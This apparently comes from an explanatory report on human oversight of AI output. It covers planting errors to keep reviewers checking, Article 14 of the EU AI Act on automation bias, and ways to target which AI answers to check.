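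Planting errors is also a much cheaper incentive than paying bonuses for accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus calculated earlier was almost $2,800 for each correct answer. If the firm instead plants errors in 5% of answers and pays her only for finding them, it needs to pay $556 for each one she finds (25 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9)). That averages $25 an answer, which is the cost of her time, and the payment doesn't grow as the tool improves.

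The firm should still ask whether those checks are worth paying for, because the tool is so accurate that spending $25 to check each answer makes sense only if a missed error costs more than about $2,800. The software must also remove any planted error that the user misses, or the safeguard will itself introduce errors.

Research on visual search offers some evidence that the method can work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2007 that people miss fewer rare targets if they occasionally get a short run of searches in which targets are common and feedback is immediate. A vendor could test whether planted errors work on text by using the same random assignment proposed earlier for certificates.

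### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The act's list includes legal research tools for judges but not for law firms.

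The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment knew that the software made mistakes, but they still checked less when they used it. So a supplier that only adds a notice about automation bias to its instructions would probably change little. Article 14 doesn't itself require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system catch errors. Planting errors in the output would be one way to measure this.

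### Checking the right answers

A reader with limited time needs to know which answers to check. General warnings don't help her choose, because they apply equally to every answer. Highlighting is meant to help, but the colours in these experiments mostly made people warier of the whole answer. Citations make checking easier but don't show which answers need it, and people opened Theta's sources about as often when it was right (27%) as when it was wrong (25%). Planted errors should increase checking of all answers, unless the firm puts them where real errors are likely.

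Descriptions of where a tool fails, such as those Cabrera and colleagues tested, are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions helped people in three fields find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately, but they add that the evidence for such targeted information is still limited.

Such a description could help a lawyer find more errors in the same time. Suppose a legal tool answers 100 questions, 30 of them about recently changed law. It gets 45% of those wrong but only 5% of the rest, or 17% overall. The lawyer has time to check 30 answers, and each check finds 90% of errors. If she picks answers at random, she finds between 4 and 5 of the 17 errors. If she checks the 30 answers about recent changes, she finds about 12. If a warning persuaded her to check 40 answers at random, she would spend a third more time and find only about 6.

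Contradictions within an answer can also show readers what to check. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of its explanations for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers with explanations. In most cases, then, people missed or ignored an error they could have found without opening a source. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

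Neither method would catch an error in a fluent, consistent answer on a subject where the tool is usually right. Someone also has to update the description of the tool's failures whenever the vendor changes the model.
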